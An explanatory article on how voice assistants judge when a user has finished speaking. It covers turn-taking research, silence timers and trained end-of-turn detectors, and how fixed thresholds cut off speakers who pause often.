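# End-of-turn detection in voice AI and who gets interrupted

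## What is a turn, and how do people know when one has ended?

End-of-turn detection, which engineers also call endpointing, is the part of a voice assistant that determines whether the user has finished speaking whenever they go quiet. Smart speakers, automated phone lines and the voice modes of chatbots all need it to avoid talking over users or waiting so long that users wonder whether they were heard. People make the same judgement in ordinary conversation, mostly without noticing, and much of the vocabulary for describing what goes wrong with machines comes from research on how people do it.

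*Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reproduces a real exchange with Amazon's assistant Alexa. Alexa asks which historical person the user would love to meet. The user calls it a great question, says "hmm", repeats "historical person", tries "maybe, uh" and gets as far as "Martin Luther King J" when Alexa interrupts with a random thought about taking notes in history class. According to the article, the software mistook the user's silence while thinking for the end of the answer.

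A turn is a stretch of talk during which one person holds the right to speak, called the floor. The user's whole answer, hesitations included, is one turn. A silence within a speaker's turn is a pause, and a silence between two speakers' turns is a gap. Alexa's mistake was a cut-off, in which the system takes a pause for the end of the turn and stops listening or starts to speak. Talking over Alexa to finish the name would have been barge-in. A friend's "mhm" while the user searched for the name would have been a backchannel, a short sign of listening that does not claim the floor. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025), a study of filmed conversations with a robot and a chatbot, points out that voice agents will respond to a user's "uh huh" as if it were a full turn.

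### Where the floor can change hands

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) gives what is still the standard account of turns, based on audio recordings of natural conversation. In this account, a speaker builds a turn out of units, each of which can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. While a unit is under way, a listener can tell roughly what it will take to complete it. The point at which a unit could be complete is called a "transition-relevance place", and changes of speaker normally happen at these points.

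Three rules apply at that point, in a fixed order. If the speaker has picked out the next speaker, for example by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to talk. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the same rules apply again at the end of the next unit. In the Alexa exchange, "maybe, uh" doesn't complete a unit, so a human listener would hear that a name was still due and wait for it.

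The same account classifies silences by where they fall. A silence in the middle of a unit is a pause and "initially not to be talked in by others". A silence after a possible completion starts out as a gap, which anyone may end, but if the original speaker continues, it turns out to have been a pause. Nobody can tell at a possible completion which kind of silence it is, because that depends on what someone does next. This is a problem for people building detectors, because the system sometimes has to decide before there is a right answer.

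People misjudge endings too. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, mention a listener who took "biscuits" for the end of a turn and started talking over the speaker's "and cheese". Such overlaps are usually short. In the 348 English telephone conversations Levinson and Torreira studied, about 38 hours of talk, both people spoke at once only 3.8 percent of the time, and the most common length of overlap at a change of speaker was about a tenth of a second. Of the 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73 percent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. When two people compete for the floor, one usually drops out quickly.

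### How fast people answer

The most common gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds (ms). In the best-known comparison across languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield, Brown and colleagues timed answers to yes/no questions in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. In all ten, speakers avoided overlap and kept silences short. The average response time ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 468 ms in Danish, with English at 236 ms, and all ten averages were within about 250 ms of the overall mean. Stivers and colleagues suspect that people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of this size makes another community's way of talking seem fundamentally different.

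An answer that overlaps the question counts as a negative number, which pulls these averages down. *Speaker-change offsets*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes medians from the same study, including 0 ms for English. The range is also wider than those ten languages show. *Expanded transition spaces*, on conversation in the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 ms between question and answer, though from only 62 pairs. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages with a much shorter average of 59 ms between turns.

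Even someone who replies after 200 ms must have begun planning while the other person was still talking, because speech takes longer than that to prepare. Levinson and Torreira compare this gap with laboratory measurements of preparation time. Naming a familiar object in a picture takes about 600 ms, with 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word, and 350 ms to work out its sounds and get the mouth ready. Describing a simple scene in a sentence takes about 1,500 ms. In Levinson and Torreira's model, the listener works out early what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining), prepares a reply, holds it back, and releases it at the first signs that the turn is about to end.

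*Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reviews the experiments that followed. In one, people answered quiz questions in which the decisive clue, such as "also called 007", came either early or late. An early clue made answers about 300 ms faster, which is hard to explain unless people plan while listening. But the faster answers took 650 ms on average, much longer than the gaps in everyday talk.

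Some researchers doubt that people time their turns mainly by prediction. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, measured Dutch, Swedish and Scottish English recordings and found that the gap was longer than 200 ms in 41 to 45 percent of speaker changes. A person can respond with a prepared vowel in about 200 ms at the fastest, so in those cases the next speaker could have heard the talk stop and reacted. Levinson and Torreira reply that reacting takes longer than this. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain short silences, so a listener needs around 200 ms to recognise that the speaker has stopped, and choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 ms. By their estimate, reacting would take about 550 ms, but 70 to 82 percent of the speaker changes in Heldner and Edlund's data came in under 500 ms.

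The reply seems right about reacting to silence, but it is weaker against the idea that people react to the sound of the last syllable or two. The two sides are closer on this point than the argument suggests, since Levinson and Torreira also think that final cues trigger the listener's prepared response.

In *Overrated gaps*, Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022) found that many of the stretches of speech researchers had counted as turns were only one or two words long, too short for anyone to plan a full reply to. They also found that speakers were often continuing their own earlier remarks instead of answering. In the German recordings, 23 percent of the stretches were backchannels. The evidence for early planning still holds, but the 200 ms figure probably overstates how often people give a considered answer that fast.

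### The cues that an ending is coming

Listeners rely heavily on grammar to judge when a turn has ended. A sentence that opens with "if" or "whenever" needs a second clause, so a listener will not take the end of the first clause for the end of the turn. Many sentences, though, could stop at several points and still be complete. Levinson and Torreira cite a speaker who says that Vera was talking on the phone to her mom. The sentence could end at "talking", "phone" or "mom", but the listener recognises from the meaning that a story is under way and responds only with "mm hm".

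Pitch and timing help listeners judge whether a turn has ended. In many languages, speakers end a turn with a characteristic melody and stretch the last syllable. But the melody can be ambiguous. In English, a final rise in pitch can end a question or signal that a statement will continue.

Researchers have tried to separate these cues by asking people to press a button when they expect a recorded turn to end. De Ruiter and colleagues, whose experiment Levinson and Torreira describe, used turns from Dutch conversations. Removing the pitch did not reduce people's accuracy, while masking the words made them clearly worse. This suggests that words and grammar matter more than pitch, but it doesn't rule out timing cues, because the recordings without pitch kept their original timing, including stretched syllables.

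A later experiment used questions such as "So you're a student at Radboud University?" and spliced in a version of "student" spoken as if the question ended there. Listeners often pressed the button at that word, before the question was over. When a recording stopped at a grammatically complete point but lacked the melody and lengthening of an ending, they pressed about 400 ms after the sound stopped, apparently because they were waiting for silence. The delay was only about 100 ms when the recording had a proper final melody. Listeners evidently need both the words and the delivery. It is less clear how they weigh the two in free conversation, and Meyer notes that speakers supply these cues quite inconsistently.

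Face-to-face conversation also has visual cues. Speakers look away and back again as they talk, and a hand still in mid-gesture suggests that more is coming. Levinson and Torreira consider the evidence weak that speakers give up the turn by looking back at the listener, although Stivers and colleagues found that gaze affected how fast people answered.

People on the phone can't use gaze or gesture, but they still have grammar, meaning, pitch and lengthening. They manage well with these, and Levinson and Torreira report that speakers change faster on the phone than in person. The difference in pauses is larger. *Durational aspects of turn-taking in spontaneous face-to-face and telephone dialogues* (ten Bosch, Oostdijk and de Ruiter, 2004) found that pauses in Dutch face-to-face conversations lasted up to four times as long as those in comparable phone calls, possibly because people who can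 be seen thinking have less need to fill the silence. Like a person on the phone, a voice assistant without a camera receives all the audible cues but none of the visible ones.

### Why silence alone cannot settle it

Heldner and Edlund measured silences in two sets of recordings in which one person guided another along a route on a map. They found that pauses within a turn were longer than gaps between turns, so timing the silence is not enough to tell whether a turn has ended.

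| | Swedish: gaps | Swedish: pauses | Scottish English: gaps | Scottish English: pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,225 | 1,496 | 8,915 | 12,002 |
| Median length | 520 ms | 640 ms | 470 ms | 580 ms |
| Longer than 500 ms | 51.1% | 59.6% | 47.5% | 56.0% |
| Longer than 1,000 ms | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.1% | 27.7% |

The medians exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the software ignored silences shorter than 180 ms within one person's speech but counted gaps between speakers as short as 10 ms. The number of long silences does not have that problem and is more informative. In the Scottish recordings, pauses made up 57 percent of all silences, 61 percent of those over half a second and 60 percent of those over a second, so a listener who relied on duration alone would learn almost nothing by waiting longer to see if the speaker had finished.

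Sacks and colleagues' rules suggest a reason. When a speaker reaches a possible completion, others have the first right to speak, so the speaker continues only after they have passed up the chance, which takes time. Dutch phone data tabulated by Heldner and Edlund fit this well. The median pause was 280 ms within an utterance and 450 ms between two utterances by the same speaker, while the median gap between speakers was 330 ms. In these data, the longer pauses tended to come where the speaker could have been finished, which is where a detector that relied on grammar would also go wrong.

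Waiting longer to reply also has a drawback, because people read meaning into silence. Levinson and Torreira cite a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." Gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies, and in experiments people start to infer that such a reply is coming at around 600 ms.

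### How much people differ

All these figures are averages over speakers. Cavalcanti and Skantze (2025), in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, studied how speakers differ, using 10,950 phone calls in US English between strangers who talked for up to ten minutes on a set topic. For each person in each call, they averaged the time between the end of the other speaker's turn and the start of that person's own, counting overlaps as negative. These averages had a mean of 300 ms and a standard deviation of 228 ms, so someone who averaged 500 ms was well within the ordinary range.

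Women answered slightly sooner than men, and older speakers slightly sooner than younger ones, while education made almost no difference. People answered more slowly when discussing sensitive topics such as perjury and drug testing than when discussing hobbies or films. In the full statistical model, sex, age and topic each explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

Because many people took part in several calls, Cavalcanti and Skantze could also separate a speaker's own habits from the effect of the pairing. The speaker accounted for about 13 percent of the variation and the pair for about 41 percent, so two people in a call resembled each other more than either resembled themselves in another call. This is the "dyadosyncrasy" of the paper's title. No pair talked twice, so the pair effect includes anything else peculiar to that one call. Still, the result is consistent with the Dutch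 recordings, where the average pause lengths of the two speakers in a conversation correlated at 0.88 or higher. People seem to settle into a shared tempo, which an assistant with a fixed waiting time cannot do.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about cut-offs, because it measured how soon people start their turns but not how long they pause during them. A person who answers quickly can still pause for two seconds in the middle of a sentence.

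### Three kinds of system

Voice systems decide when to speak in three broad ways. A silence timer uses voice activity detection (VAD), software that labels each instant of audio as speech or not speech, and declares the turn over once the silence reaches a set length. In 2022 Stanford HAI put the usual setting at 700 to 1,000 ms. A trained detector is a model that has learned from examples to estimate whether the user has finished, based on the sound, the words or both. Timers and trained detectors are both used in turn-based systems, which wait for the turn to be declared over before they compose an answer. A full-duplex model takes in and produces audio at the same time and decides continuously whether to speak. As of 2025, according to Rudaz and colleagues, the most widely used voice agents still relied on silence, and OpenAI's developer documentation suggested that ChatGPT's advanced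 voice mode was among them.

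## Why does waiting for silence cut some people off?

A silence timer waits the same length of time for every user, whatever they have just said. This works fairly well for people who pause rarely and briefly, but someone who pauses often or for a long time can be cut off in most of their turns at the same setting.

### How a silence timer works

The timer depends on a voice activity detector. One of the most widely used is Silero VAD, a small open-source model. *Speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, in the manual of the phonetics program Praat, describes how it works. The detector divides the sound into 32 ms frames and computes the probability that each contains speech. A stretch of speech begins at the first frame above 0.5 and ends only when the probability falls below 0.35 and stays there for at least a tenth of a second. These conditions help keep the detector from switching off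 in the middle of a word, for example during the silent part of a "p" or "t".

A system that waits for silence starts a timer when speech stops. According to *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* by LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, the AI model can start its reply as soon as the timer reaches a threshold the developer has chosen. The system considers nothing else, so it treats "Martin Luther King J" followed by 800 ms of silence the same as a complete sentence followed by 800 ms of silence.

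Default thresholds mostly lie between 500 and 800 ms. In November 2026, the silence timer was still the default for spoken conversation in OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build voice applications. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* shows it set to 500 ms, and the company's technical reference warns that with shorter values the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user". Amazon's Lex, which runs automated phone lines, waits 600 ms, according to an answer on Amazon's help forum, AWS re:Post. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* gives a default of about 800 ms for voice applications built on its Gemini models.

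Some developer tools combine the timer with other methods. LiveKit's *Turn-taking tuning* lists a default minimum wait of 0.5 seconds and a maximum of 3 seconds. Pipecat, another toolkit for voice agents, now uses a trained detector by default but still offers the timer as a simpler alternative, set to 0.6 seconds in the example in its *Speech Input & Turn Detection*.

Developers keep these numbers low because the user has to wait that long at the end of every turn. LiveKit's *Turn Detection for Voice Agents* points out that an 800 ms timeout adds nearly a second to each response before the system starts composing it. Google considers 2,000 ms or more too long and 100 to 200 ms too short. Besides causing interruptions, a timer that short splits one utterance into fragments, which the model understands less well without the context.

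### The chance that a silence is an ending

How well a timer works for a given speaker depends on how often they pause and for how long. Let m be the number of pauses they make for each turn they finish, and let S(t) be the share of those pauses that last longer than t seconds. Suppose the speaker finishes 100 turns. Along the way they make 100 × m pauses, of which 100 × m × S(t) are still silent after t seconds. All 100 endings are still silent too, because the user is now waiting for an answer. Endings therefore make up this share of the silences that reach t seconds:

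P(t) = 1 / (1 + m S(t))

This is the chance that the turn is over, given t seconds of silence and no other information. It rises as the silence goes on because pauses end when the speaker resumes, while the silence after a real ending lasts until the assistant replies. In the Scottish map recordings, pauses made up about 60 percent of both short and long silences because the other person ended the gaps between turns by replying, usually within a second.

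The following illustrative example assumes that pause lengths follow a log-normal distribution, in which most pauses are short and a few are very long. It uses a log-spread of 0.6, so about two thirds of a speaker's pauses are between 0.55 and 1.8 times their median pause.

Speaker A has a median pause of 0.5 seconds and makes 0.52 pauses per turn ending. These values are based on *TURNBENCH*, in which Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) labelled 30 hours of recorded English conversation between pairs of voice actors. They counted 4,254 pauses within turns and 8,197 turn endings, and the median pause was 0.51 seconds. Speaker B has a median pause of 1 second and makes six pauses per turn ending. B's values are invented and do not describe any particular group.

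| Silence so far | A: pauses still going | A: chance the turn is over | B: pauses still going | B: chance the turn is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 66% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.5 s | 50% | 79% | 88% | 16% |
| 0.8 s | 22% | 90% | 65% | 21% |
| 1 s | 12% | 94% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 s | 1% | 99% | 12% | 57% |
| 3 s | 0.1% | over 99% | 3% | 83% |
| 4 s | under 0.1% | over 99% | 1% | 94% |

After one second of silence, A has finished in 94 cases out of 100 and B in 25. The "still going" columns also show the share of pauses at which a timer of that length would cut the speaker off. A one-second timer cuts A off at 12 percent of pauses, or about once every 16 turns. It cuts B off at half of all pauses, or three times in an average turn if B keeps trying to finish. B would have to be silent for about four seconds before B was as likely to have finished as A is after one.

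In this example, the number of pauses matters more than their length. If the system waits one second, someone with B's six pauses per turn but A's shorter pause lengths would finish 57 percent of turns without being cut off. Someone with A's fewer pauses but B's longer pause lengths would finish 79 percent.

Real pauses may require a longer timer than these. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of end-of-turn detection in Turkish, found a median pause of 0.50 seconds, the same as A's. But to interrupt no more than 10 percent of those pauses, a timer had to wait 1.38 seconds, compared with 1.08 seconds for A. The Turkish speakers evidently made more very long pauses than a log-spread of 0.6 predicts.

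The value of m also depends on the situation. The Scottish map recordings had about 1.35 pauses for every gap, well over twice A's figure, although the gap count leaves out speaker changes that happened in overlap. The developer who asked for help on AWS re:Post had callers who needed to spell out things like flight numbers, and people pause between letters. The advice was to lengthen the timeout only for the question that required spelling. The same caller might pause much like speaker A when confirming a booking and much like speaker B when spelling out its code.

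### When to stop waiting

P(t) alone does not settle when the system should reply, because a cut-off and a delay are not equally bad. Let C be the cost of one cut-off and d the cost of each second of delay after the user has finished. The decision also depends on h(t), the rate at which paused speakers resume. Among people who are in the middle of a turn and have already been silent for t seconds, it is the share, per second, who start talking again at that point. The system should keep waiting while

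C h(t) (1 − P(t)) > d P(t)

The left side is the expected benefit of waiting a little longer. The user is only pausing with probability 1 − P(t). If so, they resume at the rate h(t), and each time someone resumes before the system speaks, the system avoids a cut-off, which carries a penalty of C. The right side is the expected loss from waiting. The user has already finished with probability P(t), in which case they lose d for every extra second.

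Suppose a designer decides that one cut-off is as bad as 5.6 seconds of delay. For speaker A, the expected benefit of waiting longer equals the expected harm of the added delay at about one second, so a one-second timer is right for A. At one second, the benefit for speaker B is still more than 20 times the harm. There is a 75 percent chance that B is mid-turn, and mid-turn pauses that have lasted this long end at a rate of 1.3 per second, so waiting another tenth of a second would prevent about one in eight of the cut-offs. The benefit and harm for B become equal only at about 3.25 seconds.

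The rule covers only the next moment, so it can fail at the very start of a silence. Almost nobody resumes within the first tenth of a second, so h(t) is close to zero there, and the rule taken literally would make the system speak at once. This matters little in practice because detectors usually take 0.1 or 0.2 seconds to confirm that speech has stopped. It is safer to choose the threshold T that minimizes the total penalty per turn, C m S(T) + d T, which gives the same answers for A and B.

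Tuning a single threshold on a mixed group of users doesn't solve B's problem, because the majority's habits carry more weight in the average. If one turn in ten comes from someone like B and the rest from people like A, the threshold that works best on average is about 1.7 seconds. At that setting, A waits 0.7 seconds longer than necessary at every turn, and B still gets cut off about once per turn. A threshold of 3.25 seconds would protect B, but A would wait more than three times as long as necessary, and people start to suspect an unwelcome answer after about 600 ms of silence.

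A system can do better by estimating the terms of the rule separately for each silence. *Next-Turn* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict how long until the speaker resumes, which is close to learning h(t) from the sound. Its advantage over a model trained only to classify turns as "finished" or "not finished" was largest in turns with many pauses.

### Raux and Eskenazi's cost model

In *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Raux and Eskenazi (2009) were already weighing cut-offs against delays to run a telephone line that gave bus times to the public in a North American city.

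Their model has six states. In two of them, only the user or only the system holds the floor. The other four cover the cases where neither or both hold it, with each case split by who held the floor before. Holding the floor depends on who intends or is obliged to speak, not on who is making a sound, so a user who pauses mid-sentence still holds it.

Raux and Eskenazi took their costs from Sacks and colleagues' observation that people try to minimise gaps and overlaps. Taking the floor while the user still holds it has a fixed cost. Staying silent when the floor is free has a cost that grows with the length of the silence, and ending a gap costs nothing. The system can't observe whether the user has finished, so it estimates the probability and picks the action with the lower expected cost. It ends the turn once the expected cost of speaking drops below the expected cost of waiting. (The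 paper's text has "higher" at this point, but its formulas require "lower".)

The estimate starts with the probability that the user has finished their turn when the silence begins. As the silence lengthens, the system updates that probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the starting value is a speaker's average, 1/(1 + m), the result is the P(t) given above. Raux and Eskenazi improved on the average by using what the caller had just said and what the system had asked. The most useful clue was a score for how likely the recognised words were to form a complete answer. After a question such as "Is this correct?", a "yes" is probably the whole turn, so the system does not need to wait for silence. In tests on recorded calls, the system ended 30 to 40 percent of turns before the detector had registered a pause.

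Raux and Eskenazi's rule weighs the penalty for a cut-off against the whole silence so far, while the waiting rule weighs it against only the next moment, but the practical effect is similar. In their live test, they set the penalty at 5,000 for a cut-off and 1 for each millisecond of silence. With those settings and the log-normal pauses of the example, a system using their rule would answer speaker A after about 0.7 seconds and speaker B after about 2.3.

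The system they ran would not have given B that much time, because it calculated S(t) from the average pause in its training calls. It also modeled pauses with an exponential distribution, under which someone who has been silent for three seconds is as likely to resume in the next second as someone who has just stopped.

For ten days, the bus line used either the new model (171 calls) or a fixed 555 ms timer (148 calls). The model cut the average response delay by 193 ms. Its cut-off rate was 1.5 percent lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results are averages over all callers, so they don't show whether a few callers got most of the remaining cut-offs. Raux and Eskenazi also chose the costs themselves, though they suggest that user studies would be a better way to set them. Setting the costs is still a weak point of any such rule, because C stands for how much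 an interruption bothers or hinders someone, which surely differs from person to person.

### When the detector mislabels the sound

Users can also be cut off because the detector mislabels their speech as silence. The silence timer then starts while they are still talking, so the system can interrupt them even if they never pause. When the detector mislabels noise as speech, the timer keeps resetting and the reply comes late.

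Quiet speech is prone to the more harmful of these errors. According to OpenAI, a higher speech threshold may work better in noisy surroundings but requires louder audio to activate the system. That is likely to hurt people with soft voices, people far from the microphone and anyone whose voice fades towards the end of a sentence. In the formula, words the detector misses count as extra pauses or lengthen existing ones. A soft-spoken user can therefore have a higher m and S(t) than a loud user who talks in the same rhythm.

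Phone lines have a similar effect. Phone audio produces lower speech probabilities, according to Together AI, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Its example settings for such calls lower the speech threshold to 0.01 and lengthen the required silence to 1,000 ms. At a threshold that low, almost any sound can count as speech, so a television in the background might keep the system from ever detecting enough silence to end the turn. Amazon offers three levels of noise tolerance for Lex. According to AWS's *Configuring voice activity detection sensitivity*, the higher levels could lead to "false negatives", or missed speech, in very quiet places. LiveKit and Pipecat both recommend filtering out noise before the sound reaches the detector.

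Detectors can also miss very short sounds. By default, Pipecat's detector needs 0.2 seconds of sound before it confirms that someone has started speaking, and Pipecat warns that a longer setting may miss quick answers such as "yes" or "no". If a user manages only a brief sound between two silences, the timer may keep running and count the whole stretch as one long silence.

Breathing is harder to classify. LiveKit lists trailing breath sounds, short pauses, fillers and hesitations among the things a basic detector can't tell apart. If the detector labels a breath as speech, the silence timer restarts. This only delays the reply after a finished turn, but mid-sentence it gives the speaker a little more time. If the detector labels the breath as silence, the timer keeps running while the user inhales before the next clause.

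## How do trained detectors tell a pause from an ending?

For each silence, a trained detector estimates the chance that the turn is over, using the words, the sound of the voice, or the recent audio from both sides of the conversation. Suppose one caller stops after "I'd like to book a flight to" and another stops after "I'd like to book a flight". A silence timer waits equally long for both. A good detector might estimate a 2 percent chance that the turn is over after "to" and a 60 percent chance after "flight".

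These percentages are invented, but they show how much a detector can help. Let q be its estimate when the silence begins, and let S(t) again be the share of the speaker's pauses that last longer than t seconds. After t seconds of silence, the chance that the turn is over is

P(t) = q / (q + (1 − q) S(t))

Speaker A in the earlier example has a median pause of half a second. Based on silence alone, the chance that A has finished is 94 percent after one second. With the detector's estimate, it is about 14 percent after "to" and over 90 percent after "flight", so the system can answer the request that ends in "flight" and keep waiting for the name of the city after "to".

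### Detectors that use the words

A language model takes the words so far and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ekstedt and Skantze (2020), in *TurnGPT*, turned OpenAI's GPT-2 into an end-of-turn detector. They added a marker for each of the two speakers to its vocabulary and put the right marker at the start of every turn in their training dialogues. The model learned to predict a change of speaker the same way it predicts the next word. The probability it gives to a speaker marker serves as the probability that the turn could end there.

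After "I'd like to book a flight to", a model should assign most of the probability to place names and little to a change of speaker. After "I'd like to book a flight", a change of speaker is plausible, but so are "to", "from", "for" and other continuations. "Which city do you want to fly to" is complete even though it ends in "to", so a list of words that can't end a sentence could not replace these predictions.

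Earlier turns matter too. In a dialogue that Ekstedt and Skantze made up, one person begins a turn with "yesterday" and then describes a meeting in the park. The other asks when they will meet again, and the answer is "tomorrow". TurnGPT gave a low probability of a speaker change after "yesterday" and a much higher one after "tomorrow". When Ekstedt and Skantze removed the earlier turns, the probability after "tomorrow" dropped considerably, since a turn that opens with that word usually continues.

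Ekstedt and Skantze trained TurnGPT on eight collections of dialogue, including requests to assistants, typed chats and transcribed conversations. Its score was the average of its accuracy at real changes of speaker and its accuracy everywhere else, so guessing would score 50 percent. TurnGPT scored 91 percent on the assistant dialogues and 82 percent on transcribed speech. A version trained only on assistant dialogues scored 79 percent on the transcribed speech. All these scores are slightly inflated because Ekstedt and Skantze picked the decision threshold that worked best on the test data.

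LiveKit's first detector applied the same idea to live transcripts. It was a small English-only language model with 135 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It used the last four turns of the conversation and took about 50 ms to produce each estimate. The system used the estimate to lengthen or shorten the silence timer, which still determined when the turn ended.

LiveKit's *Improved end-of-turn model cuts Voice AI interruptions 39%* describes a larger successor with about 500 million parameters, which LiveKit trained to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model. The training data included call-centre transcripts and synthetic dialogues full of addresses, phone numbers and card details. Digits have no grammar and the pitch tends to stay flat, so people dictating a phone number give few signs that they have finished. The earlier version predicted an ending after every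 digit, but the newer one can infer from the assistant's question that a US number needs ten digits and wait for the rest.

According to LiveKit's *Turn detector*, the model recognises 99.3 percent of real endings in English, but it also predicts an ending in 13 percent of the cases where the user is going to continue. The system still waits for a minimum silence, so these errors cut the user off only when the user resumes after that wait.

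Some of these errors would remain even with a perfect language model. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* describes a customer who orders one large pizza and pauses. The customer may be finished or may be about to add garlic bread, and the transcript so far is the same either way. The caller who has said "I'd like to book a flight" presents the same problem.

A transcript also arrives late and may contain errors. Even correct transcripts vary. One speech recogniser writes "forty two" where another writes "42", so LiveKit had to include both styles in its training data. Fillers are probably the most damaging words to leave out. *Smart Turn v2*, a post by Daily, the company behind Pipecat, notes that transcription models often omit "um" and "hmm", which are some of the clearest signs that a speaker wants to continue. LiveKit now plans to replace its text detector with one that uses sound.

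### Detectors that use the sound

Pipecat's *Smart Turn Overview* describes how Smart Turn, the trained detector that Pipecat uses by default, works with a voice activity detector. Once the user has been silent for about 0.2 seconds, Smart Turn analyses the most recent 8 seconds of the user's turn and classifies it as complete or incomplete. If the turn is classified as complete, the system can answer. Otherwise the system keeps waiting, but ends the turn anyway after 3 seconds of silence.

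The model is tiny by current standards, with 8 million parameters in an 8 MB file, according to Daily's *Announcing Smart Turn v3 with CPU inference in just 12ms*. It uses the encoder of Whisper Tiny, the part of a small speech recogniser that converts sound into a numerical summary. A simple classifier then uses this summary to classify the speech as finished or unfinished, without producing a transcript. One decision took 12.6 ms on a fast server processor and 95 ms on the slowest that Daily tested.

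Daily built much of the training data from written sentences. For version 2, Daily had a language model discard unsuitable sentences, which removed 50 to 80 percent of the sentences in some languages. A language model then cut sentences off near the end and added a filler, so that a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower stopped at "the, um". Daily ended the unfinished text with a comma so that the synthetic voice reading it aloud would sound like someone with more to say. Other examples had a filler in the middle of a complete sentence, so that the model would not treat every "um" as a sign of an unfinished turn.

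Smart Turn had difficulty with very short answers because they contain little sound to judge. Daily's *Smart Turn v3.2* reports 40 percent fewer errors on utterances such as "yes" and "okay" after Daily added short recordings and fixed a fault in the training process. The same update added café and office noise to the training data.

LiveKit's 2026 detector uses both what the user says and how it sounds. According to LiveKit, one branch converts the speech into the kind of input a language model uses for text, and the language model extracts the meaning without a transcript. The other branch tracks timing and intonation. A final component merges the two into a single estimate of whether the user has finished. In the pizza example, that estimate can reflect whether the customer's pitch fell on "pizza" or stayed up.

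At launch, this detector analysed only the user's current turn. The full version now also uses the assistant's last message. LiveKit gives the example of "seven", which is a complete answer to a question about the number of guests but only the start of a phone number. A smaller version, v1-mini, doesn't use the assistant's message, so a user who says "seven" has to rely on intonation to show whether they have finished. According to LiveKit's code reference, v1-mini receives only about the last 1.2 seconds of audio for each estimate.

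The tests in LiveKit's announcement still show cut-offs, so the announcement goes too far in calling end-of-turn detection "a solved problem" for systems built with its tools. The surrounding timer also limits what any detector can do. With the new model, LiveKit waits at most 2.5 seconds by default, and if an estimate takes longer than about a second to arrive, the system ends the turn.

These limits matter a lot for someone who often makes long pauses. Speaker B in the earlier example pauses six times per turn, with a median pause of one second. Even if the detector classified every pause correctly, a 3-second limit would cut B off in about 18 percent of turns, and a 2.5-second limit in about a third.

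### Predicting the next two seconds

Smart Turn and the text detectors classify whether the user has finished. Voice Activity Projection (VAP) predicts who will be talking over the next two seconds, and the system uses that prediction to determine whether the turn is ending. In *Voice Activity Projection*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) trained the original model on 2,205 telephone conversations. Its input was both speakers' audio and a record of when each had spoken.

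VAP divides the two seconds into four bins of 200, 400, 600 and 800 ms. The later bins are longer because the more distant future is harder to predict precisely. For each speaker, a bin counts as active if speech fills a large enough share of it. Two speakers with four bins each give eight yes-or-no values, which combine into 2⁸ = 256 possible futures. In one, the caller stays silent for 600 ms and then resumes while the agent says nothing. In another, the agent starts after 200 ms and the caller remains silent.

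At every moment, the model spreads its probability over these 256 futures. Training compares this prediction with what happened in the recording, using the cross-entropy loss

L = −log p(k)

where k is the future that occurred and p(k) is the probability the model had given it. The loss is small if the model gave that future a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Nobody has to label where turns end, because the next two seconds of the recording supply the answer.

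Ekstedt and Skantze predict the eight values jointly because separate predictions lose information. For example, the caller and the agent may be equally likely to speak after a silence, with exactly one of them speaking. A model that predicts each person separately gives each a 50 percent chance of speaking. Treating those chances as independent implies a 25 percent chance that both will talk at once and a 25 percent chance that neither will. A joint model can instead assign 50 percent to the caller alone and 50 percent to the agent alone.

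Ekstedt and Skantze decide whether a silence is a pause (a "hold" in this literature) or a change of speaker (a "shift") by comparing two small groups of futures. In the hold group, the current speaker is active in the last two bins and may be active or silent in the first two, while the other person is silent throughout. The shift group is the same with the roles swapped. If the hold futures have a total probability of H and the shift futures a total of K, the chance of a shift is K / (H + K). With H at 0.30 and K at 0.10, it is 25 percent.

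The same method can predict a shift while someone is still talking, if the shift group also allows the current speaker to be active in the first bins. It can also predict backchannels, since these are futures in which the listener makes a brief sound and the speaker carries on.

Ekstedt and Skantze tested the model using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses events or reports events that did not occur. The model scored 0.899 on holds and shifts combined, but this overstates how well it told them apart, because holds were so much more common that always answering "hold" would have scored 0.843. On shifts alone, the model scored 0.51. However, it had to answer within the first 150 ms of silence, long before most timers would have decided.

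Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler measure in *Real-time and Continuous Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*. For each person, they added the probabilities of speech in the first two bins, which cover the next 600 ms, and converted the two sums into shares. They called each person's share p_now, and computed a similar value, p_future, from the last two bins. During a silence, the model predicts that the person with the higher p_now will speak next.

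In Japanese travel-agency conversations, this prediction scored about 76 percent, where guessing would score 50. Giving the model's main layers 20 seconds of audio worked no better than giving them one second, although an earlier layer still processed the longer recording. With one second, an update took about 15 ms on an ordinary processor, fast enough for live use.

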